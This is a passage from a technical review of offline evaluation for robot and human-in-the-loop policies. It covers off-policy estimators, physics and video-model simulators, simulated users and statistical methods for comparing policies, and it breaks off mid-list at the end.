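Suppose a model predicts that 30% of viewers will play the film with picture A and 40% with B. Its prediction for the new policy is 1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 40%, or 36.7%. The six visits suggest that the model's prediction for B is too low, and the correction adds 5 percentage points. The result, 41.7%, is the same as with inverse propensity scoring because the log happens to contain A and B in exactly the expected proportions. When the proportions differ from those expected, the doubly robust estimate usually varies less than the inverse propensity estimate if the model predicts reasonably well, because the weights multiply only the model's errors.

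The method is called "doubly robust" because its estimate is correct on average if either the logging probabilities or the reward predictions are correct. In Li's benchmark, estimating the probabilities barely affected it. For longer runs, however, the correction again multiplies weights together, so the estimate can have enormous variance.

Fitted Q evaluation does without weights. It learns Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the new policy from then on. Each round of training moves the network's output towards

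reward + γ × Q(s', π(s'))

where s' is the next situation in the log, π(s') is what the new policy would do there, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The first round learns immediate rewards, the second adds rewards one step later, and so on.

Fitted Q evaluation can combine parts of different runs. Suppose a robot grasps a cup well in one logged run but then drops it, and in another run grasps the cup badly but places it correctly. If the situations after the two grasps are similar enough, the method can estimate the result of a good grasp followed by a correct placement, even though no run contains both.

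Fitted Q evaluation can be biased. The log may contain no example of the action π(s') in situation s', so the network has to extrapolate, and each round of fitting carries any error back to earlier steps. *DT²* (2026) argues that such errors tend to cancel when two policies are compared, so rankings may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. The errors cancel only if they are similar for both policies. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) reports tasks where fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated poor policies, which can rank them above better ones.

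The method also has its own settings, such as network size. Choosing them without live results is another selection problem, and according to *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022), there is no obvious reason why it should be easier than the original one.

Time limits introduce a further bias. If a trial ends after 30 seconds, a robot that was about to succeed looks the same in the log as one that was stuck. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bias by giving credit to situations in timed-out runs that resemble those in successful runs. But the method evaluates the policy that produced the recordings, so a new policy still has to be tried at least once.

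### How well do the estimates rank policies?

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was best overall. The most dependable, a hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation, came within 10% of the best method's accuracy in only 30% of the conditions. Every method was less accurate on long runs, especially those that use weights. Poor estimates of the logging probabilities made hybrid methods less accurate than simple reward prediction. This differs from Li's result, perhaps because Li studied single decisions, where errors in the probabilities do not multiply.

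Fu and colleagues tested whether such methods could rank policies for simulated robots. In one group of tasks, the data came from learning agents that had tried many different actions, and the candidate policies had trained on the same data. The rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.69. In the other group, which is closer to what most developers have, the data came from more varied sources, including human operators, and the policies had trained separately. The correlation for this group was 0.25.

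The best result on a real robot comes from *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019). The policies it evaluated picked objects out of a bin by taking whichever action their Q network scored highest. Such a policy depends only on how the Q values rank the actions, so doubling every value changes the network's error but not the chosen action. Irpan and colleagues therefore measured only whether the network gave higher values to good actions than to bad ones.

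They call an action feasible if success is still possible afterwards. Every action in a successful run must have been feasible, but a failed run may contain many good actions and one fatal mistake, so its actions have no labels. The score, SoftOPC, is

average Q over actions in successful runs − average Q over all logged actions

The table shows rank correlations with the share of successful grasps.

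| Score | Simulation, training objects | Simulation, new objects | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error (the usual training loss for Q networks) | −0.37 | −0.51 | +0.48 |
| Sum of advantages (compares logged actions with the policy's preferred ones) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| SoftOPC | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

On the real robot, networks with a higher training error tended to grasp better, the opposite of the result in simulation. SoftOPC ranked the 15 real-robot policies almost perfectly from 4,000 recorded grasps of objects that were not in the live test.

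These policies' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and such a wide spread makes them easier to rank. SoftOPC also requires a task that either succeeds or fails, and a Q network, which policies trained by behaviour cloning do not have. Irpan and colleagues assume that the recordings are broad enough to represent the situations a good policy would reach, and they call this a strong assumption.

Using the same log to train and evaluate a policy also makes the estimate too high, because training favours whatever happened to look good in that log. Li found that splitting the data only for the reward model made this bias worse. Training policies on one part of the data and evaluating them on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but the resulting estimate describes the training procedure, not the final policy trained on all the data.

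### Why demonstrations are hard to reweight

A careful demonstrator does nearly the same thing every time in a given situation, which is good for imitation but leaves little overlap with other policies. In the lane example, the demonstrator always steers −0.5x. Policy D steers −0.5x + 0.1, so its action never matches the recorded one at the same x, and every weight is zero.

Natural variation in the demonstrator's commands does not help much if there are several controls. Suppose the commands to each of an arm's six joints vary independently along a bell curve, and a new policy's commands have the same spread but are shifted by one standard deviation at each joint. The average squared weight is e for each joint and e⁶, or about 400, for all six. A log of 10,000 decisions would have an effective sample size of about 25, even for a single step.

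Many robot policies always give the same output for the same input. Inverse propensity scoring then works only if the demonstrator gave exactly that command, which almost never happens with continuous controls. Fu and colleagues worked around this by treating such policies as if they added a little random noise, but the overlap with the demonstrator's commands remains small if the noise is small.

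Adding deliberate noise during recording would also help here, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained policies to recover from small deviations. The noise adds variety, and the team knows the probability of each disturbance because it chose those probabilities. But a policy that drifts a metre from the centre of the lane would still be far outside the recordings.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that to evaluate a policy, a log needs to cover only the situations that policy reaches, while finding the best policy requires coverage of the situations the best policy reaches. A log may therefore be good enough to evaluate a slightly modified controller but useless for a radically different one.

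### When people respond differently

All these methods assume that an action in a given situation has the same effect whichever policy chose it. This assumption often fails when people are involved. Suppose picture B did well in the log partly because it was unusual. Once the service shows it twice as often, viewers get used to it, and the share who play the film falls from 50% to 30%. The new policy then achieves 1/3 × 25% + 2/3 × 30%, or 28%, instead of the estimated 42%. That is worse than the old policy's 33%, and more data from the old policy would not have corrected the estimate.

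If the log records how often each viewer has seen B, and some viewers have seen it many times, the developers can treat that count as part of the situation. They must then deal with a long sequence of connected decisions instead of many separate ones. Even this may be impossible for a brain-controlled cursor, because reweighting signals recorded with one decoder cannot reproduce how the user would learn to aim with another. The same problem arises when a robot's help changes a person's goals.

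*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory of performative prediction to policies that change both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next. Standard methods ignore these changes. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) try to forecast such changes from a log. They assume that performance may change over time but that the way it changes stays the same. For example, if viewers have tired of earlier pictures at a steady rate, the log can help predict how quickly they will tire of B. But if people develop a new habit only after the new policy is released, the log contains no pattern from which to predict it.

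## Can a simulator or a model of the user stand in for live trials?

A log contains no data on situations that only a new policy would reach. A simulator can generate that data because it computes a response to whatever the policy does. For the results to be useful, the simulated world has to respond to actions roughly as the real one would. Simulated sensor readings also have to resemble real ones in content and timing, since the system uses them to correct its errors. If a person is in the loop, the simulator must reproduce that person's reactions too.

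### Matching a physics simulator to a real robot

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real recordings. They worked mainly on how the arm moves and how everything looks, and did not try to copy the real scenes exactly.

To match the real robot's movement, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and compared the simulated gripper's path with the real one. With the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper missed a drinks can that the real gripper had picked up in the demonstration. The researchers then used an automatic search to adjust the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the paths matched closely. To match the appearance, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied textures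 from real photographs onto the objects and recoloured the arm.

They also introduced the mean maximum rank violation, which measures ranking errors. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages these over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 20% of the time on the real robot. A simulator that swaps the first two has violations of 0.05, 0.05 and 0, which average 0.03. One that swaps the last two has violations of 0, 0.55 and 0.55, which average 0.37. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is far more serious.

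The table compares three ways of predicting how well six policies did on a real robot, averaged over three groups of tasks.

| Method | Mean maximum rank violation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on held-out recordings | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Simulator, averaged over many random appearances | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Simulator, matched to the real appearance | 0.056 | 0.924 |

The six policies included the same model at the start and end of training, so some of the comparisons were easy. But the offline error was tested on the same comparisons and still did badly.

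Matching only part of a scene's appearance to the real one could make the simulator rank policies less accurately than no matching at all. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, the rank violation was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 when the researchers matched the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 when they matched all three. They suspect that inconsistencies between parts of a scene disturb the policies. Friction and weight needed less precise matching, since plausible changes to them altered success rates moderately but the simulator's results still agreed closely with the real robot's.

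SIMPLER also reproduced some finer effects. On the real robot, covering the table with an unfamiliar pattern lowered success by 25% on average, and an unfamiliar plain colour lowered it by only 4%. The simulated drops were 24% and 2%. However, someone has to build each scene, and the scenes contain mostly rigid objects filmed by fixed cameras. Cloth and liquids are much harder to simulate.

### Testing policies inside a video model

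A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. Several recent ones generate video, so a policy can be tested without anyone modeling the objects by hand. The policy chooses its first movements from a real image, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy chooses its next movements from those.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team used its Veo video model to simulate robot trials. The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each generated run succeeded. The simulated results ranked the policies accurately, but success rates were lower than in real trials.

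The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For one policy, the predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across four kinds of change. Four points are weak evidence about the size of each effect, but the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower success the most. It also revealed dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated run the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and in another it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scenes with props.

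Each run lasted only eight seconds, and contact with small objects was often unrealistic. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

Later models have produced very high correlations, but some of the tests are easier than they look. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with real-robot results across three policies on four tasks. Pooling the tasks makes a high correlation easier to get, because a model that only predicted which tasks were hard would get some correlation without being able to rank the policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but it gives the video model each policy's sequence of actions. The policy never reacts to a generated image, so the test is not closed-loop.

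Results for the same video model can also differ greatly between tests. The table shows Pearson correlations for two models, Ctrl-World and BWM, from ProWorld, the *BWM* paper (2026) and the benchmark *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Reference | Ctrl-World | BWM | Best model in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldArena benchmark, reported in *BWM* | Physics simulator | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
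| *WorldFailBench* | Physics simulator | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| *ProWorld* | Real robot | 0.33 | – | 0.95 |

The WorldArena test used five versions of one policy, chosen to differ in ability. *WorldFailBench* used five policies of three designs and computed the correlation separately for each of 20 tasks before averaging. Random variation between runs does not explain its low correlations, because repeating the runs in the physics simulator gave a correlation of 0.94. The tasks and how the models were adapted may also have differed, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

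Some video models with high rank correlations still misrank the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two video models with a physics simulator on eight policies. The paper's own model ranked all eight correctly. The other had a rank correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the three strongest policies. They succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, but the model estimated 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which put the best policy last of the three.

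### Generated success

A missed grasp should leave the object on the table, but a video model may show the gripper lifting it anyway. Demonstrations contain few failures, so training mainly on them gives the model few examples of what follows a bad action.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often a world model predicts success for actions that fail. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered actions in a physics simulator to find out which ones failed. A world model trained further on its usual data predicted success for 80% of 484 failures. When the further training included verified failures, this fell to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. On a real arm, the share of failures for which the generated outcome looked more like success than failure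 fell from 90% to 33%.

A model that always predicts failure would predict success for 0% of failed runs, so a lower figure is not always an improvement. In the simulated test, one retrained model also predicted failure for more of the successful runs, 38% compared with 31% before retraining. On a different set of longer tasks, the original model predicted success for 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for more than 99% of the successes.

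Wang and colleagues added simulated failures to ProWorld's training data. Before the change, the line that best fitted its results was

generated success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4

in percentage points, so a policy that never worked would have scored about 18%. Afterwards the line was 0.82 × real success + 10.5. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so it gave little indication of how much the exaggeration had shrunk.

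ProWorld also predicts the positions of the robot's joints, because many policies use these as well as images. A simpler system might assume that the arm carried out its last command exactly. The policy would then receive incorrect joint positions whenever the arm lagged behind or hit something.

A model that predicts how often a policy fails may not predict how it fails. In one of Zhang and colleagues' block-sorting tasks, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of its runs in the physics simulator and failed while putting the block down in 16%. In one video model, the figures were 6% for grasping and 46% for placing. A developer relying on the video model would have worked on placing, although grasping caused more failures in the simulator.

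The video models were also poor at predicting where a policy stops working. Turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, the models underestimated the size of the change in 95% of cases.

Developers also have to decide whether each generated run succeeded, and they often use another AI model for this, which introduces its own errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its automated judge was more lenient than people, and in some runs the judge reported success or near-success although the scene had hardly changed.

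### When the corrections arrive

Adding the feedback loop to an offline test does not help much if the test leaves out the sensor readings that would correct the system's errors. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) studied this with a simulated two-wheeled robot that followed a figure-of-eight path. The robot estimated its position from its wheel rotations and used occasional sightings of known landmarks to correct the drift in that estimate. Its controller received only the estimate.

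They compared six estimators. The simplest used only the wheels, and another, an extended Kalman filter, combined wheels and landmarks according to how uncertain each was. The other four added a neural network's corrections to one of these two. The researchers tested all six under 24 sensing conditions, such as noisier measurements or longer periods without landmarks, and scored each in three ways:

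- Replay ran the estimator on a recorded drive, including its landmark sightings, and measured the error in position.
- The rollout started from a point in the recording and continued for 20 steps, or two seconds, with wheel data but no landmarks.
- The closed-loop test let the estimator steer the robot and measured its distance from the path.

Replay error had a rank correlation of 0.923 with the closed-loop error, and selecting by it gave an estimator other than the best one in 5 of the 24 conditions. The rollout's correlation was 0.774, and selecting by it gave a non-optimal estimator in 18 conditions. With six estimators, a random choice would be wrong in 20 on average. Most of these mistakes raised the closed-loop error only slightly, because several estimators were nearly as good as the best. The average selection regret was 0.5 centimetres for replay and 2.7 for the rollout, though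 the worst case for the rollout was 12 centimetres.

The rollout might have done worse because it predicted too far ahead or because it had no landmarks, so Raghavan and Singh varied both. The table gives rank correlations with the closed-loop error.

| Length of rollout | Landmark corrections at every step | No landmark corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 20 steps | 0.92 | 0.77 |
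| 80 steps | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Long rollouts were nearly as informative as short ones if corrections continued. Without corrections, choosing by an 80-step rollout gave the wrong estimator in every condition, with an average regret of 76 centimetres. An estimator that drifts badly over eight seconds may be excellent in use if a landmark usually appears within one second.

In another test, the researchers fed each predicted position back to the controller, used its command to predict the next position, and repeated this for 20 steps. This resembles real use more closely than replaying recorded wheel data, but the correlation was only 0.743 and the test led to the wrong choice in 20 conditions. An error in the estimated position now also changed the steering, and therefore the next predicted position. Both kinds of error accumulated because the rollout still had no landmarks to correct them.

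That experiment used a different controller, and replay was also much less useful for picking the best estimator with it. Replay still had the highest correlation, 0.853, but selecting by replay gave the wrong estimator in 18 conditions, compared with 15 for the rollout without landmarks. Replay's advantage in selection therefore depended on the controller.

Controllers respond differently to errors of the same size depending on how quickly the errors change. Raghavan and Singh gave a controller several artificial sequences of errors, each with a root-mean-square size of 0.30 metres. A rapidly alternating error led to a tracking error of 0.25 metres, while a lasting displacement led to one of 0.64 metres. Slow errors were also more harmful than fast ones when people steered a cursor with their wrists.

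A video model faces a harder version of the 80-step test, because only its first image is real and nothing corrects it afterwards. Raghavan and Singh did not test video models, so it is still unknown how quickly the rankings deteriorate with them.

### A model of the person at the controls

For a brain-controlled cursor, the simulator also needs a user. Willett, Young and colleagues (2019) built one in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* to choose decoder settings without trying each one live. They studied two settings in particular, the gain β, which sets the cursor's top speed, and the smoothing α:

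new velocity = α × old velocity + (1 − α) × β × decoder output

The simulated user sees the cursor after a delay and estimates its current position using the commands sent in the meantime. It then pushes the cursor towards the target with a strength that depends on the distance, and brakes according to the cursor's speed. The model adds decoding noise that matches the real user's in size and pattern over time. The simulated user can correct for this noise only after the delay.

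Willett and colleagues fitted the model separately to three people with paralysis and brain implants. In most sessions, they fitted it to one four- or five-minute block with a single gain and smoothing setting, then predicted performance under the other settings. Across 134 blocks, the predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in total movement time, time to reach the target, time to settle on it, and path straightness. The model correctly predicted that a higher gain gets the cursor to the target sooner but makes it harder to stop there, so total time is lowest at an intermediate gain. It could also predict the effects of target size and distance, including cases where movement times departed from Fitts' law.

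To predict performance under new settings, the model has to account for users changing how they steer, so it assumes that they quickly find the amount of braking that minimises movement time. This assumption worked for changes in gain and smoothing, but the study did not test whether the model could predict slower learning, such as weeks of practice with an unfamiliar decoder.

The researchers then used the model to design a new function that speeds up fast movements while keeping slow ones slow. In live tests, two people reached targets sooner with this function than with a standard decoder whose settings the researchers had also optimised using the model, and they stopped about as precisely with both. One of the two had not taken part in the earlier validation. These results are better evidence for the model than a good fit to existing data, because the researchers used it to choose the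 settings before anyone had tried them.

The model could simulate a million movements under 4,000 combinations of settings in a little over two minutes on a laptop processor. However, it needs refitting each session because the noise in the brain signals changes from day to day. It also simulates the decoder's output rather than the neurons, so it cannot evaluate a new decoder that extracts different information from them.

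An alternative is to keep a real person in the loop and simulate only the brain signals. Cunningham and colleagues did this to test bin widths, generating spikes with a simple formula that relates each neuron's activity to the arm's movement. *A closed-loop emulator that accurately predicts brain-machine interface decoder performance* (Liang and Kao, 2022) replaced the formula with a neural network that produces more realistic activity.

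An emulator operated by a real person reproduced the conclusions of three published decoder studies, as well as details such as how long the cursor took to settle on a target. Using a real person removes the need for a mathematical model of how people correct errors. But the three conclusions were already known, so this is a weaker test than predicting a new result. The person using the emulator can also feel where their arm is, which helps with control, while many implant users cannot.

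### Language models as simulated users

A few equations can describe much of what a cursor user does. People living with a household robot make more varied choices, which a language model can produce from a written description of the person and the situation. However, plausible choices are not enough for ranking robots. In Patel and Chernova's simulated homes, one robot did better than another with a scripted user but far worse than it when a language model played the user.

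Even one unrealistic habit in a simulated user can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose robot A makes 10 useful moves and 2 mistakes a day, and robot B makes 20 useful moves and 8 mistakes. Each useful move saves the person one action, and each mistake takes one action to undo. A simulated user who never gives up saves 8 actions a day with A and 12 with B. If real people switch a robot off after its fifth mistake of the day, B makes only about 12.5 useful moves and saves them about 7.5 actions, fewer than the 8 they save with A.

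Simulating a thousand users with the same language model would not reveal this error, because all of them might be too patient. A test like that of Willett and colleagues would reveal it by recording how often real people undo a robot's actions and when they switch it off, then checking whether the simulated users do the same with a robot that was not used to set them up. The simulated users' patience would have to change with the robot's behaviour roughly as real people's does, though they would not have to match any individual.

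### The simulator's own gap

Running a policy in a simulator exposes it to the consequences of its own actions, but it also adds a distribution shift that live use would not have. Octo-Base, one of the policies that Li and colleagues tested, never picked up a can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but it succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the recoloured versions. Another policy was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance, so a poorly coloured arm could have changed their ranking. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. The weakness was therefore real, but it would not matter on a robot with an ordinary arm.

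The direction of the error also varies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated success rates slightly above the real ones, whereas Google DeepMind's were too low. A team therefore cannot correct a new simulator's scores by subtracting a standard amount. Driving simulators have a similar problem, since the same planner can score quite differently depending on how the surrounding traffic behaves.

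Choosing the policy with the best simulated score tends to favour policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulated gripper holds objects too firmly. A policy that picks up cups by the rim might succeed 90% of the time in simulation but 50% in reality, while one that grips them around the middle might succeed 85% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. A team choosing by simulated score would pick the first. The more policies the team compares, the more likely it is that one of them benefits from such an error, and training a policy in the simulator directly rewards doing so. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on robot navigation in which policies trained in simulation could exploit its imperfections.

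Video models pose another risk when a policy is unusual. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that generative models can be confident even far from their training data. If a new policy grasps cups in a way that no earlier robot did, the video may look as convincing as one of a familiar grasp, even though the training data included no recordings of what happens next.

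## How can a team detect the gap before release?

Logs and simulators have gaps of their own, so a team eventually has to check its offline score against closed-loop results. It can do this with models it already has, then use the comparison to decide how far to trust a new model's score.

### Decide what the score has to predict

A team first needs to decide whether it will use the offline score to predict the level of live performance, to shortlist models or to pick the one to release. It can then evaluate the score by prediction error if it is predicting the level, regret@k if it is making a shortlist, and selection regret if it is picking a single model.

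The team should also set the acceptable error before it sees any results, for example a regret of at most 5 percentage points. Otherwise, it can easily look at a scatter plot afterwards and find some sense in which the offline score predicted closed-loop performance.

### Score a varied set of models both ways

The team then takes perhaps ten to thirty models, scores each on the hold-out set and runs each in closed loop. These models should differ in the same ways as the team's future candidates will, such as in training data size, network type and random seed. *Critical Interval MSE* is a useful template because its policies fall into groups whose members differ in only one respect. The team can compute the rank correlation and regret for the whole set and for each group.

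If the offline score has to predict the level of live success, the team can fit a curve from score to live success using all the models but one, use the curve to predict live success for the model left out, and repeat for every model. The average error shows how far off the prediction is likely to be for a new model of the same kind.

The live tests have to be fair to every model. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four policies on a robot arm that moved objects between bins. Software chose the next policy at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. Changing which side the camera and bin were on altered one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the difference between that policy and its closest rival. If someone moves the camera after a team tests one model and before it tests another, the effect will look like a difference between the models.

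### Three ways to misread the correlation

A third factor can drive both measures. Suppose a team trains six models, two on each amount of data:

| Model | Demonstrations | Offline error | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5.0 | 20% |
| B | 50 | 5.2 | 30% |
| C | 100 | 4.0 | 50% |
| D | 100 | 4.2 | 60% |
| E | 200 | 3.0 | 80% |
| F | 200 | 3.2 | 90% |

The rank correlation of −0.83 between error and success is misleading, because within each pair the model with the lower error does worse. The correlation comes entirely from the amount of data, since more data lowers error and raises success. Subtracting each pair's average from both columns removes the effect of data and leaves a correlation of +1. Cowling found no such reversal, but hold-out error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. A team can make the same check by ranking its models by the suspected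 factor alone and seeing whether the offline score predicts success any better.

The correlation between offline scores and success rates also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a team uses offline scores to predict success rates, and the predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points. If the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with them. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the prediction errors are the same size. Adding a few broken models to the set can therefore easily raise the correlation without making the score any better for choosing between good models.

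A low correlation can also be misleading, because live results are noisy. If the models' true success rates average around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each model gets 20 rollouts, even a perfect offline score would have an expected correlation of only about 0.5 with the observed results.

The third problem comes from trying many metrics. With eight models, a useless metric has about a 5% chance of a rank correlation beyond ±0.74. A team that tries 20 unrelated useless metrics has a 64% chance that at least one will exceed that threshold. For the 67 metrics that Abbas and colleagues tried, the chance would be 97% if all were useless and unrelated, but many overlapped, which lowers it. A team can correct for the number of metrics it tries, and it can also choose a metric using one set of models and check it on another.

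### How many models and rollouts?

The usual approximate interval for a correlation starts by converting it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

The 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Converting both ends back to correlations gives the interval for ρ. Wang and colleagues found a ρ of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving across eight designs. The interval for z is then 1.47 ± 0.88, so the correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.98. With the same ρ, the interval would be 0.72 to 0.97 for 15 models and 0.80 to 0.95 for 30. The formula treats the models as a random sample, which published driving designs are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

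Comparing two offline metrics takes even more data. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs of simulated and real trials.

A team also needs enough rollouts to estimate each live success rate precisely. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the 95% interval for a success rate near 50% is about ±30 percentage points with ten rollouts and ±10 with 100. Most of the 13 robot policy papers in Arkhangelskiy's survey used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition, and none reported confidence intervals.

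To compare two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of rollouts per policy is

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) while keeping the false-positive rate at 5%.

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |

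Testing both policies from the same starting scenes can reduce these numbers, because scenes that are easy or hard for both policies no longer add noise. If the 70% and 80% policies have different outcomes in only 20% of the scenes, about 155 pairs are enough.

The number of independent observations may be smaller than the number of attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a robot benchmark in which nobody resets the scene between jobs, so each job depends on the state in which the robot left the scene after the last one. It recommends treating a whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs. Similarly, 16 people who each try to reach 100 targets do not provide 1,600 independent results.

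### Stopping early

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful when one policy is clearly better. But if a team runs an ordinary significance test after every tenth trial and stops at the first significant result, it will wrongly find a difference between two equal policies about 19% of the time over ten checks, instead of the intended 5%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets a team check the results after every trial. The team sets the maximum number of trials and the false-positive rate in advance. A program then calculates, for each number of trials, how far apart the two policies' success counts must be to justify stopping.

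In one experiment, two saved versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. The better version's hold-out error was only 16% lower, which gave little indication of how much more often it would succeed. In another comparison, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and STEP reached no decision. If those were the true success rates, the team would have needed to set the maximum at about 500 trials per policy.

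A newer method also uses partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence value of 1 and update it after each pair of trials:

evidence ← evidence × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The scores run from 0 to 1, and a program chooses ξ, also between 0 and 1, before each pair. Testing stops when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If ξ stays at 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.4 higher in every pair, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, so the test would stop after 17 pairs.

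On five simulated tasks, this method needed 598 rollouts instead of the planned 2,000. STEP, which used only success or failure, needed 1,280. Part of the reduction, however, comes from comparing average progress instead of success. In a real apple-cutting task, the new method detected a difference in average progress after 29 trials per policy, but no test detected a difference in success within 50. For a team that cares only about finished jobs, a difference in progress is no substitute for a difference in success.

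Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each rollout by recording how long every successful placement took. With 25 to 30 rollouts per object, comparing the full distributions of these times distinguished two of the three closest pairs of policies. But a different distribution does not always mean a better policy. ACT was very fast more often than its two closest rivals but slower on average, so it ranked first or third among the four policies depending on how Arkhangelskiy summarised the times.

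Reporting the best of several noisy results inflates the success rate, as it did for the checkpoints that Mandlekar and colleagues tested. *SuperSuit* (2026) warns of the same bias in its own results, even though it chose the best of only three checkpoints, each tested with 20 rollouts. If all three had a true success rate of 50%, the best measured rate would average about 59%. New rollouts of the chosen checkpoint would give an unbiased estimate.

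### Build probes for situations the recordings lack

A probe set contains situations that are rare or missing in ordinary recordings, each with a known correct response. In the lane example, policy C, which never steers, had a lower error on the recordings than policy D, which steers with a slight bias. If the team adds positions spread evenly up to a metre either side of the centre and labels them with the demonstrator's correction, C's average error on these positions is 0.25 and D's is still 0.1. D now ranks above C, which matches how the two policies drive.

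Probes for a robot arm could include:

- **First movements:** images of the arm at rest, with the demonstrator's first real movement as the correct answer. This would turn Cowling's proposed check for arms that never start into a score.
- **Recovery states:** a closed, empty gripper above a cup, or a plug that is out of line with its socket.
- **Disturbed starts:** the usual task with the arm or object a few centimetres from its usual position.

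The team can use these situations offline or as starting points for short live runs. For example, it could place the empty gripper above the cup and see whether the policy opens the gripper within five seconds. This takes much less time than waiting for the policy to miss a cup by itself.

Abbas and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of the operator correcting a bad grasp and 50 of the operator correcting a misaligned plug. They collected these mainly for training, but a team could hold some back as probes. The researchers also recorded demonstrations with different lamps and backgrounds and kept one extra example of each condition for testing.

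When a robot works with people, the probes should include people who are not in the training data. Tiezzi, Apicella and colleagues did this for a humanoid robot that shakes hands and accepts packages (*Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2025). They trained a network to recognise each behaviour from the robot's joint movements, then checked whether it could recognise the movements that a policy predicted. The resulting score agreed with live success better than the alternatives they tried. But the people in the recordings were reacting to a robot that an operator was controlling, so the score cannot show how someone would react to a clumsy handshake from the policy.

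Probes cover only failures that someone has thought of. A team can add each new failure from live trials to the probe set, but it should keep some probes out of training. It also needs to check that the probe scores track live results, as it did for the ordinary offline score.

### Compare live inputs with the recordings

Once a system starts receiving live inputs, the team can use a classifier-based two-sample test to see whether they differ from the recordings:

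1. Take equal numbers of recorded and live inputs and label each with its source.
2. Train a classifier on some of them to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

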